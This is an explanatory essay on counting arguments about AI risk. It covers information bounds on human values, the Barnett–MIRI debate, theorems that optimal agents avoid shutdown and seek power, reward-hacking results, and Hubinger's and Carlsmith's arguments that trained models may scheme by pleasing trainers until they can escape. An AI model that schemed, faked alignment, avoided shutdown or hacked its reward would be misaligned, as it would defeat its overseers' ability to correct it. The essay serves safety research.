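In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave and that it uses to train them. Suppose a document of this kind has 25,000 words, or about 150,000 characters with spaces. Plain text takes eight bits per character. But Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries only about one bit per letter for readers who know the language, because they can guess much of what comes next.

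| What someone has to convey | Bits |
|---|---|
| Every weight of a network with 62.5 billion weights | 10¹² |
| A human genome | about 6 × 10⁹ |
| A 25,000-word document, as plain text | 1.2 million |
| The same document, to a reader of English | about 150,000 |
| A ten-word instruction, to the same reader | about 60 |
| A choice from a million ideas the reader already has | 20 |

None of these figures measures human values. The genome puts a rough upper limit on the information in whatever part of them is innate, though a genome also needs a living cell to read it. The document relies heavily on the reader already understanding words such as "honest" and "harm". The table shows that the number of bits in human values depends on what the reader knows, just as the probability of a long chord depends on how the chord is chosen.

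### What labels can carry

Developers also convey values through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to prefer the kind of answer people choose when they compare two. Each comparison has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit. Conveying everything in the 150,000-bit document this way would take at least 150,000 comparisons.

Real labels carry less information, because people make mistakes and disagree. If errors are random, a label with a 75% chance of matching the intended answer carries about 0.19 bits. Specifying the document would then take about 800,000 labels.

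Labels don't have to supply all the information about human values, though, if the model has already learned the relevant concepts from human text. The bound for learners with a prior shows how much this can reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose the labels contain no errors, and we want 99% confidence that the learner is wrong on at most 1% of new cases. If the right rule takes 150,000 bits to pick out, about 10.4 million examples are enough. About 1,850 are enough if the same rule is one of a million equally weighted ideas that the learner already has.

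A small amount of training can make a model's behavior worse as well as better. For example, training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

More labels can average out random errors, but they can't remove a bias the raters share. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, points out that slaveholders using RLHF would have trained an AI to argue for slavery. A model that learns what raters like to hear may also learn to flatter them. Harms also worries that nobody knows the right answers to some moral questions a constitution would have to settle, such as how to weigh the interests of people who don't exist yet.

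A shorter instruction is also not reassuring by itself. In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, one participant argues that better models make *every* goal easier to point to, including bad ones. Suppose it takes 20 bits to pick out "what is good for people" and 15 to pick out "what raters approve of", and training favours a goal in proportion to 2^−length. If both goals fit the training data equally well, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of seeking approval. The odds would be the same if the goals took 1,020 and 1,015 bits, because they depend only on the difference in length.

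That is a real objection to treating a model's knowledge as a solution. But it also makes the complexity of human values less important in itself, because even a very complicated goal can be learned if the data rule out the simpler ones. Nobody has measured the description lengths of the goals in question, and it's not clear that training favors goals with shorter descriptions.

### What did language models change?

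OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, could answer everyday moral questions sensibly and usually did what people meant. Matthew Barnett argued that year, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that this should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. Barnett separated two tasks that they had described as difficult:

- specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person
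- getting an AI to care about maximising that function.

Barnett claimed progress only on the specification task. That task requires more than an AI that understands human values, since such an AI might lie about them or say nothing. People must also be able to obtain its judgements and use them. GPT-4 would tell anyone who asked whether an outcome was good or bad, and Barnett considered its answers nearly as accurate as an average person's.

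Barnett had evidence that MIRI had expected this to be hard. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. In a 2017 talk, he described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey told it to fill a cauldron and left out everything else he cared about. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. An Arbital page described a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns its true value to us, and said that having one "probably solves the whole problem".

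Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misunderstood the argument. He said that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what humans would approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting the right thing into its preferences, and the complexity of human values mattered because it made that harder. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. They might be part of the machine if anyone could build it, but they don't bring anyone much closer to building it.

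Soares objected to Barnett's standard, arguing that answering moral questions as well as a person is different from identifying something a superintelligence could safely pursue to the limit. He didn't think ordinary people could do that directly either, although careful people might manage it indirectly, such as by telling the AI to work out what humanity would want after much more thought. When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares said that if one of the coming models were trained only on text written up to 1990 and asked what superintelligent machines should do, it wouldn't invent such an indirect scheme. That would test originality more than knowledge of values, and Soares conceded that it was only loosely related to the ability in question.

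Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, disputed the idea that a short pointer helps. He argued that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good is also short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. But a stranger on the phone lacks the context and can't keep up with a fast machine, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decisions. Bensinger's broader challenge, which is harder to answer, is to show how a model's good judgement would come to control what a more powerful system does.

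Barnett's own footnotes support both sides of the dispute about the history. MIRI's 2017 research agenda states that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals must also be built to pursue them, which is what Yudkowsky and Bensinger say they always meant. The same agenda also states that nobody could write out an operator's intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks, which is the difficulty Barnett had in mind. It proposes that machines learn values from examples, as they learn to recognise cats.

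The clearest change concerned when AI would come to understand language. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If AI had acquired language just before it became superintelligent, nobody would have had time to use its understanding for alignment. Bensinger has acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected models to handle language this well so early.

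Barnett later argued more simply that many people around 2015 worried an AI would follow a slightly flawed goal to its literal extreme, but language models mostly don't treat instructions that way. This is good evidence that current systems don't behave like the enchanted broom. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do with far more power, and Barnett didn't claim otherwise. He considered the problem of getting an AI to care unsolved.

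One participant in the discussion granted that current models care about our preferences and said the question was whether powerful ones would do so robustly. They would have to keep the right goal in unfamiliar situations, have no competing goals, and stay reliable when something optimises hard against them. A model trained to score outcomes can have exploitable flaws, as the Go program KataGo did, and an AI that searches for the highest-scoring outcomes is in effect searching for those flaws.

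### Does the whole case rest on counting?

Gyges (2026) thinks so. The creationist holds that working proteins are too rare to find, and Gyges reads MIRI as holding that AIs that don't kill everyone are too rare to find. The evidence is a series of quotations:

- In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" would do nothing we consider worthwhile. (A utility function gives every outcome a score.)
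- A LessWrong page on orthogonality says that any claim about all minds a million bits in size has 2^1,000,000 chances to be false.
- In 2022 Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism referred to "unbounded degrees of freedom" in the choice of goals.
- In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however it was trained.

Gyges replies that nobody draws minds at random. A network with random weights produces noise. Developers start from existing systems, train them on mostly human-written data, and choose objectives that reflect human concerns. Gyges concludes only that the size of the space of possible minds can't show that disaster is nearly certain, not that AI is safe.

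That reply is right about random drawing, but random drawing would almost never produce a capable mind either. Scherlis and Belrose's estimate implies that it would miss even a small language model, yet training found one. Random drawing would also miss a very simple goal. If only one goal in 2⁵⁰ will do, a random draw has less than one chance in 10¹⁵ of hitting it, so the argument doesn't depend on values being complicated. Since the argument would rule out capable AI and simple goals along with complicated ones, random drawing is the wrong model of training.

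Some of Gyges's evidence is weaker than the rest. Gyges treats "vanishingly unlikely" as a technical term that only makes sense for comparing the sizes of spaces, but people also use it for anything they consider extremely improbable. The 2013 sentence is about what a random utility function would do, and it may be true even if no developer would choose one at random. Gyges also cites work on learners that avoid the no free lunch theorems by giving a program of length *n* a weight of 2^−*n*. This weighting makes the size of the space less important, but it also gives little weight to any goal that takes many bits to describe, which is what the pessimists are worried about.

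Defending the conclusion without assuming blind drawing requires a reason why training would find capability but miss values, and MIRI's researchers offer one. They argue that training will correct false beliefs about chemistry or economics because a model that holds them will fail at many tasks, but a model with the wrong final goal can be just as good at chemistry. Learning some of human morality also doesn't create pressure to learn the rest, whereas general reasoning helps with almost every task.

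One reply is that trainers can choose what training penalises. If they reward considerate behaviour across thousands of situations, a model that lacks it will score badly, just as it would for making mistakes in chemistry. This seems correct for situations the trainers include and can judge. The asymmetry remains where two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, because both then receive the same score.

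Harms defends the book on these grounds and quotes an example from its online material, in which you train an AI to paint your barn red. The AI might come to care about red barns, but it might also come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or your approving looks, and most likely it ends up with a mixture. All of these produce a red barn in training, but they could lead to very different behaviour in a smarter system. Harms compares this to overfitting, where a learner picks up accidental features of its data along with the intended pattern.

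This is a much better argument than one about all possible minds, because it considers only the goals that fit the training. But it can still turn back into counting possible goals, as when the book's online material says that most possible goals related to friendly role-play would have bad results if an AI pursued them hard. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, respond with the example of a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. Most possible motives for sharing cookies may not be generous, but nobody concludes from this that the co-worker is probably trying to poison people.

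The cookie example shows that listing possible motives doesn't establish how likely each one is. It doesn't show that AIs are like co-workers, whose motives we can judge from what we know of other people and ourselves. A similar problem arose when Mingard and colleagues trained neural networks on handwritten digits. Counting the possible answers predicted far too many errors, because training favoured a small, useful share of them. Researchers could check those answers against the correct digits, but nobody can yet check what a model would do if it had enough power to take over.

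### Is training like evolution?

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how closely a system's behaviour in training determines its eventual goals. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who enjoy ice cream and use contraception.

Barnett and colleagues consider this a poor guide to training. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network directly, so it is more like a brain learning from experience. A child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably grow up to condemn it too.

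*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* adds another difference. Evolution had no way to point early humans at "inclusive genetic fitness", but language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early. A model can know these concepts without being motivated by them, but learning them early still makes them more likely to shape its motivations.

Harms agrees that trainers have an advantage over evolution because they can anticipate new situations and prepare a model for them, but questions whether they will anticipate enough. Harms imagines a digital copy of a person who has edited their own mind to want only endless accounting work. Training data contains practically no examples of how to treat such a being, just as nothing in our ancestors' lives prepared them for condoms. Harms also notes that reinforcement learning, like natural selection, acts on behaviour and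 not directly on what the system cares about.

Both replies have some force. Direct control over the weights explains why training can fit behaviour so closely, and human text makes the intended goals more likely to be learned than a count of all goals would suggest. But neither lets us predict how a learned goal will extend to a situation that nobody thought to include. The barn example and the overfitting comparison give reasons to expect some errors, but not to be nearly certain that the errors will be catastrophic.

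### How bad is a near miss?

The difficulty of specifying human values depends on how much error is tolerable, as well as on how accurately they can be specified. *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) claims that a future without detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. This is different from claiming that human values are complex, in the sense of needing a long description. A phone number is short, yet one wrong digit reaches a stranger, while a novel is still readable with a few misprints despite being much longer.

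Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. An AI that had every human value except a taste for novelty might fill the universe with one excellent experience repeated forever. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and says that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value. But he adds that if aliens had evolved just these qualities, we might want to be their friends, which is in tension with the idea that every detail of human values has to be right.

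How much harm comes from specifying human values almost correctly depends on how those values combine. Suppose ten things matter equally, and there are ten units of resources to divide among them. The best plan gives each one unit. An AI that knows about only nine gives each of those 10/9 of a unit and the tenth nothing.

If the worth of a future is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, the best plan scores 10 and the AI's plan scores 9.49, a loss of about 5%. If the worth is the product of the amounts, the best plan scores 1 and the AI's plan scores 0. The AI is nine-tenths right in both cases. Boredom and consciousness seem to belong in a product, since an experience nobody has is worth nothing, however pleasant it would have been. A taste for a particular style of music seems more like a term in a sum.

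Having more options can make a near miss in an AI's values worse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that cared about something like us would probably replace us, because we wouldn't be its favourite among all the things it could make. People bred wolves into dogs for a similar reason. Gyges calls this another counting argument, but it doesn't assume that anything is drawn at random. If one alternative in 10,000 suits the AI better than humans do, an AI that can choose from a million will find about a hundred that it prefers. The argument does assume that the AI wants the best available thing of its kind and has no particular attachment to the people who already exist, unlike human parents, who don't usually want to exchange their children for better ones.

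Survival is also an easier target than a perfect future. Yudkowsky has said that by "alignment" he doesn't mean an exact match with human values, and that current methods can't reliably produce even an AI that doesn't kill everyone. An AI could have strange tastes in art and a mistaken view of population ethics and still not kill everyone. So we can't work out how precise an AI's goals must be for people to survive by counting the bits needed to describe everything we value.

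People may also have time to correct an AI whose goals are slightly wrong. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through a long period in which it is hard to control but far from able to defeat humanity, much as Microsoft is today, and they expect developers to find and fix problems along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares think that fixes tested on weak systems have to work the first time on a system strong enough to defeat humanity. Developers can tolerate quite a large error in an AI's goals if it will accept correction, but if it would resist, they need to catch the error before it is able to resist.

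## Theorems about most reward functions

Researchers have proved some of the counting arguments about AI. Their theorems specify a space of possible goals and define "most" precisely, so critics accept the count. They question whether a trained system's goals resemble a draw from that space, and whether "power" has its ordinary meaning in the proofs.

### One ending against two

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep options open and avoid shutdown. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. A reward function gives each situation a number, and a policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward.

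In the simplest case, Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can finish with either a cherry or an apple. If each of the three endings has a value, and any assignment of values is as likely as the same values in a different order, then each ending has the same chance of being the best. Going right is therefore optimal with probability 2/3, ignoring ties.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example with three possible endings, in which going left leads to death and going right leads to one of two fruits. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death gets the 10 in two of them, and a fruit gets it in the other four. Any three different numbers give the same result. If there were 999 endings on the right instead of two, going right would be optimal for 99.9% of the assignments.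 Death is usually not optimal because the example has only one way to be dead and several ways to be alive, not because the argument assumes that death is unpleasant.

### Swapping rewards

Most environments are more complicated than a single fork. Turner and colleagues compare everything the agent can do after each action. Suppose that whatever it can do after going left has a counterpart after going right. The proof then works by swapping:

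1. Take any reward function for which going left is better.
2. Swap the rewards of the states on the left with those of their counterparts on the right.
3. Going right is now better, because the agent can collect there whatever it could have collected on the left.
4. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements of the same rewards favour right as favour left.

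This argument assumes only that every rearrangement of the same rewards has equal weight, so it doesn't need a probability for every possible reward function. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

Exact counterparts are hard to find, but a broader version of the theorem covers agents that maximise their long-run average reward. For most reward functions, such an agent won't settle permanently in a given state if it has several others to choose from. Models of an environment often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so optimal agents tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They define "power" as the reward an optimal agent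 could collect from a given state, averaged over many possible goals.

### Agents that aren't optimal

Turner and Tadepalli showed that the result doesn't require optimality, which trained systems rarely achieve. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and produces a choice. The procedure is retargetable from death to fruit if some swap turns every setting that leads to death into one that leads to fruit. If *n* different swaps do this and never produce the same setting twice, at least *n* settings lead to fruit for every one that leads to death.

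The value of *n* is 2 both for an agent that picks the best ending and for one that picks the worst. The agent that picks the worst ending therefore survives under two-thirds of the possible assignments of values, so the theorem evidently has little to do with wanting to survive. An agent that reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only on a 1 is also retargetable, but an agent that always chooses death is not.

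To apply this to machine learning, Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training process as the procedure and the reward function as its setting. They expect better training methods to be more retargetable, since a useful method can produce systems for many different tasks. That seems right, but the theorem is about the number of possible settings, and developers choose theirs. A good taxi service is also retargetable. Most addresses a passenger could give are far from the passenger's home, but people who ask to go home nearly always get there.

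### When a proxy rises and the true reward falls

Developers often can't write down the reward they want, so they train on a proxy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when this is guaranteed to be safe. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is one point per clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic alone, the proxy rises from 0 to 1 and the true reward falls from 2 to 1. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room either always or never.

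This pair becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, cleans the attic nine times out of ten and never cleans the bedroom scores an average of 0.9 on the two-room proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that in every environment with a finite number of states and actions, a pair of reward functions is unhackable over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) only in two trivial cases. Either one of the functions rates every policy the same, or both rank all policies in the same order.

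Two reward functions can rank a set of policies in the same order but disagree once random mixtures of those policies are allowed. Suppose three policies score 0, 4 and 10 on the true reward, and 0, 6 and 10 on the proxy. An agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose between the worst policy and the best scores 5 on average under both. Switching from the coin toss to the middle policy raises the proxy to 6 but lowers the true reward to 4. Only a proxy whose spacing exactly matches the true reward's rules out every such switch, and that proxy ranks all policies just as the true reward does.

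A non-trivial unhackable proxy still doesn't exist if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that nearly always take the same action in a given state, because every action probability can still vary slightly within either set. Skalse and colleagues concluded that such a proxy always exists if the set of policies is finite, as it is when the agent can't randomise.

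*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding a condition. If each policy is represented by a point that records how often it visits each state and takes each action there, the points must not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on a line, and any proxy that distinguishes between two policies either ranks them as the true reward does or reverses that ranking, so no interesting exception is possible.

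The theorem for stochastic policies uses a demanding standard, because a single harmful change of policy makes a pair hackable, even if training never makes that change. A robot that fully optimises the two-room proxy cleans both the attic and the bedroom, which earns at least two points of true reward, more than either policy in the random example. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote flawed proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and argues for one that separates reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the true one.

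### From the theorems to a trained network

The three results make different assumptions, and each needs a different fact about training before it can predict what a network will do.

| Result | Space | Measure | What would connect it to a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies keep options open | Reward functions over a finite set of states | Equal weight for every rearrangement of the same rewards | Evidence that the network pursues a goal nearly optimally, and that training could as easily have produced the rearranged goals |
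| Retargetable procedures favour larger sets of outcomes | Settings of a decision or training procedure | Equal weight for every allowed rearrangement of a setting | Evidence that developers' choice of settings is close to random in the respects that matter |
| Only trivial pairs are unhackable | Pairs of reward functions, over all stochastic policies | None, since one harmful change is enough | Evidence that training on the proxy leads through a harmful change, and that the loss is large |

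Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to connect the power-seeking results to trained agents. They consider all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and assume that training picks one of these uniformly at random. These reward functions can differ in any situation that training never included, such as a real opportunity to prevent shutdown.

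Counting only the goals that fit the training data is better than counting all possible goals, because it takes the training into account. But treating everything that fits the data as equally likely is the assumption that failed in Mingard and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. Goals may not generalise as well as digit recognition does, but counting them can't show whether they do.

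The count also depends on how finely we divide the world into states. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has eight states and the agent could otherwise settle in one of two, Dreamland contains the best state 80% of the time, so most goals favour something very like shutdown.

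One could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply, but anyone who accepts it must give up the equal weighting of rearrangements that led to the conclusion about shutdown.

Thorstad also objects that rearranged values matter only if the agent could easily have had them. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values favour a crime, and adding more possible crimes increases the proportion without making the person any more dangerous.

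Turner now holds a similar view and counts both power-seeking papers among the irrelevant counting arguments. In the usual training methods, reward determines how strongly each experience changes the network. The network need not end up pursuing reward, a point already made in a footnote to the 2022 paper. So a theorem about what is optimal for most reward functions may be little help in predicting what training produces. Trained systems could still be unsafe, since a network that doesn't pursue reward could pursue something else.

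### More options need not mean more power

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random. In a one-off choice between two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one. In a series of choices, it tends to favour actions that leave it more choices later, for the same reason that Pac-Man tends to go right.

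Gallow also finds that agents tend to preserve their own desires. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that it will choose *a*. The three possible results are *a* with new desires, *a* with old desires, and *b* with old desires. If each is equally likely to be the one the agent currently likes best, it will keep its desires two-thirds of the time.

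But an agent can tend to keep its options open without tending to stay alive or gather resources. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Roulette can lead to many more choices, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

It is also unclear whether eliminating humanity would give an agent more choices. Humans might threaten its existence, but they also create decisions it wouldn't otherwise face. Gallow adds that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help with many goals, but most people sensibly decide that trying to become one isn't worth the time and the risk of failure.

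### Power that suits almost any goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. Tarsney considers agents that maximise the expected value of final outcomes, and doesn't assume that they add up rewards over time. An agent has more power in this framework if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. How strongly a random agent favours power depends on what "wider" means:

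- If one position offers everything another does and something more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it.
- If it extends the available probabilities in every direction, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose it, because it can make a better outcome slightly more likely.
- If it is wider only after someone relabels the outcomes, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it, but sometimes no more likely.

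The result about extending the range in every direction is the best answer to the critics because it holds for every goal except complete indifference, so it doesn't depend on counting goals or deciding how to weight them. Survival comes close to meeting the result's condition, since a living agent can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its death. Money and computing power may come close too.

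Gallow had objected that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrifice, it is useful only in the trivial sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that the result also implies that an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept at least a small sacrifice or risk to reach it.

Few real choices meet the condition exactly, because nearly every action rules something out. Thorstad would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught. A successful robber can buy more things but can no longer bring about a future in which the robbery never happened. Someone who cares about that would lose options they value as well as gain new ones. The same would be true of an AI that cared about how it gained power.

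Tarsney also proves that without more information about goals, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4 and leave the rest at 1/12 each.

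An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers to rule it out, which gives it a 100% chance of a good result instead of 11/12. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers to make that one likelier, which gives it a chance of 1/4 instead of 1/9. In both cases, any outcome could equally well be the exception. Treating the outcomes alike therefore doesn't determine which position a random agent will choose, much as choosing chords "uniformly" didn't determine the answer to Bertrand's question.

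The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would appeal to agents with most goals, unless they already had very good prospects or would have to give up a lot to pursue it. The theory predicts much less in a world where many powerful agents hold one another in check.

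Power over outcomes doesn't always come at other people's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each therefore has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random goals, and allows that their goals might predictably make them averse to seeking power. Tarsney writes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". But estimating how likely an agent is to seek power when it is unlikely to succeed and would lose a lot by failing would require well-founded assumptions about where its goals come from and what it stands to lose.

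## The counting argument for scheming

The counting argument for scheming already takes training into account, because it covers only the goals that would lead a model to behave well in training. Its supporters think most of these goals belong to schemers, because almost any goal, if the model wants it badly enough, gives the model a reason to please its trainers until they can no longer stop it.

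The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra compares an AI's trainers to a child who has inherited a huge business and must hire someone to run it. Some candidates sincerely want to help. Others want to please the child, and will make the business look healthy whether it is or not. Schemers want the business for their own purposes. All three kinds of candidate may do equally well at the interview.

### Hubinger's count

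*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Evan Hubinger, 2022) assumes training so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its trainers want. Models could still do what the trainers want for different reasons. In a comparison Hubinger takes from Buck Shlegeris, God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him. Blaise Pascal cares about something else, perhaps mathematics, and follows it to stay out of hell.

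There is only one way to want exactly what God wants, so there is only one Jesus. There are several Luthers, because people can have different copies of the Bible and different but equivalent ways of reading it. There are far more Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything as long as he fears punishment.

Hubinger's best guess was that training produces schemers by default. How much this matters depends on the odds, which Hubinger measured in bits. If the odds favour schemers by ten bits, or about 1,000 to 1, developers might reverse them with modest changes. If the odds favour schemers by 10,000 bits, developers may need a fundamentally different way of training. Hubinger didn't know how many bits it was.

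### Carlsmith's strict and hazy versions

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined the argument at length. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the stretch of time over which training pushes it to do well. Carlsmith considers four kinds of model that would earn a high reward:

- One values what the trainers specified, gold coins in this episode.
- One values something that closely matches it in training, such as round gold things.
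- One values the reward itself.
- A schemer values something beyond the episode, such as having as many paperclips as possible for all time, and collects coins as a way of gaining power later.

The first three need fairly specific goals, while a schemer could equally well want staples or happiness. According to the strict counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer because more schemers than non-schemers would earn a high reward.

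Carlsmith doesn't accept this inference. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If he chose at random, he probably ate Chinese food. But if he chose a cuisine first, and he loves Mexican food, the number of each kind of restaurant hardly matters. Training might similarly favour one whole kind of model over another.

Carlsmith does find one version persuasive, the hazy counting argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so we should take scheming seriously unless we have a good reason to think training avoids them. The number of goals still matters in this version. For example, a model could also behave well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith gives that very little weight because so few goals would lead to it.

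Carlsmith calls the hazy argument "not especially principled" and suspects that it may seem persuasive partly because other people take scheming seriously. Even so, the argument accounts for much of Carlsmith's estimate of about a 25% chance of scheming. That estimate assumes that developers have used standard methods to train a model on long, varied tasks, and that the model is somewhat better than humans, has coherent goals and understands its own situation.

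Carlsmith says his 25% estimate is a gut judgment. The strict count would make scheming nearly certain. Giving each of the four kinds of model an equal chance would happen to produce 25%, but grouping the three kinds of non-schemer together would produce 50%.

### Why more training examples may not help

Bayes' rule puts the argument in its strongest form. After training, the odds that a model is a schemer are

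odds before training × (chance of the observed behaviour from a schemer ÷ chance of the same behaviour from a well-meaning model).

If both models would behave identically in every training case, the fraction is always 1, and multiplying the odds by it leaves them unchanged, even after a million cases. The outcome then depends entirely on inductive bias.

Hubinger illustrates this with another of Cotra's examples, in which a network learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. It could do this by colour or by shape, since both rules fit the training pictures equally well. When researchers swap the colours, the network always goes by colour. So the bias can be strong and consistent even when the data don't favour either rule, but one can't discover which rule it favours by counting the rules that fit.

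In ordinary learning, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, because wrong hypotheses make mistakes and each example rules out a share of them. A schemer that behaves perfectly in training makes no mistakes there, so no number of training examples can rule it out. The guarantee for ordinary learning also covers only cases that come from the same source as the training examples, and a real opportunity to seize power would not.

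Even a small difference in behaviour can offset a very large difference in numbers. Suppose there are 2^100 schemers for every well-meaning model, and a schemer is 0.1% less likely to produce each training result. About 69,000 results would make the odds even. Carlsmith makes a similar point about gradient descent. If each step can rule out half the remaining goals, 100 steps can overcome odds of 2^100 to 1, and training a large model may take more than a million steps. But the steps help only if they rule out schemers faster than non-schemers, which requires some difference between the two that training responds to.

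### When schemers would behave differently

A model that doesn't yet know it is in training has no reason to pretend. If it cares about gold coins over all time, it will sometimes give up coins now to get more later, and training will penalise it for that. Developers can design tasks that tempt such a model to make this trade, but they have to do so before it understands its situation, and they may not know when that happens.

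Scheming also takes effort. A schemer has to work out that pleasing its trainers will serve its goal, then keep checking whether it has a real chance to escape. Carlsmith compares this to planning a crime in a state where the police watch everyone and constantly set traps. Active sabotage is harder still. Doing badly on purpose at a task the trainers can check lowers the schemer's reward by definition.

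Traps could catch some schemers, because a schemer would take a fake opportunity to misbehave and a well-meaning model wouldn't. Hubinger expects this to work on early schemers but not on more capable ones. Retraining a caught schemer may also just make it more careful about which opportunities it takes. A tool that could read a model's goals from its internal workings would provide evidence that behaviour doesn't, but Hubinger thought the tools of 2022 were far from good enough.

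Scheming might not protect the hidden goal. A model that behaves well only to gain power later will behave the same in training whether it wants paperclips or staples. Hubinger infers that the goal will stay fixed, because changing it would do little to improve the model's performance in training. But Katja Grace, whose objection Carlsmith reports, argues that if the goal makes no difference to behaviour, nothing keeps it fixed, and other pressures in training could gradually change it. A model that expected this would have less reason to scheme. The number of possible goals is relevant only if scheming is a good strategy for most of them, and Carlsmith isn't sure that it is.

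### The parallel with overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave the best-known reply. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024), they construct a parallel argument with a conclusion that everyone knows is false:

1. A network has to learn a fairly specific function to do well on new data.
2. A network that overfits, or merely memorises its training data, can do almost anything on new data.
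3. So more of the networks that fit the training data overfit than generalise.
4. So training should produce a network that overfits.

They apply this reasoning to a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 possible functions. After training on 992 pairs, about 10^430,096,561 functions still fit the training data. The share of these that get at least half the other sums right is so small that standard high-precision software rounded it to zero. The network nevertheless learned to add pairs it hadn't seen. The same reasoning implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more bad functions, but wider networks usually generalise better.

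Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which can fail even for dice. If we applied it to every orientation a die could land in, we would predict that dice often stop on a corner. They think the hazy argument has the same flaw, since someone could just as easily say there are "lots of ways" to overfit. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI at perhaps 0.1% or less.

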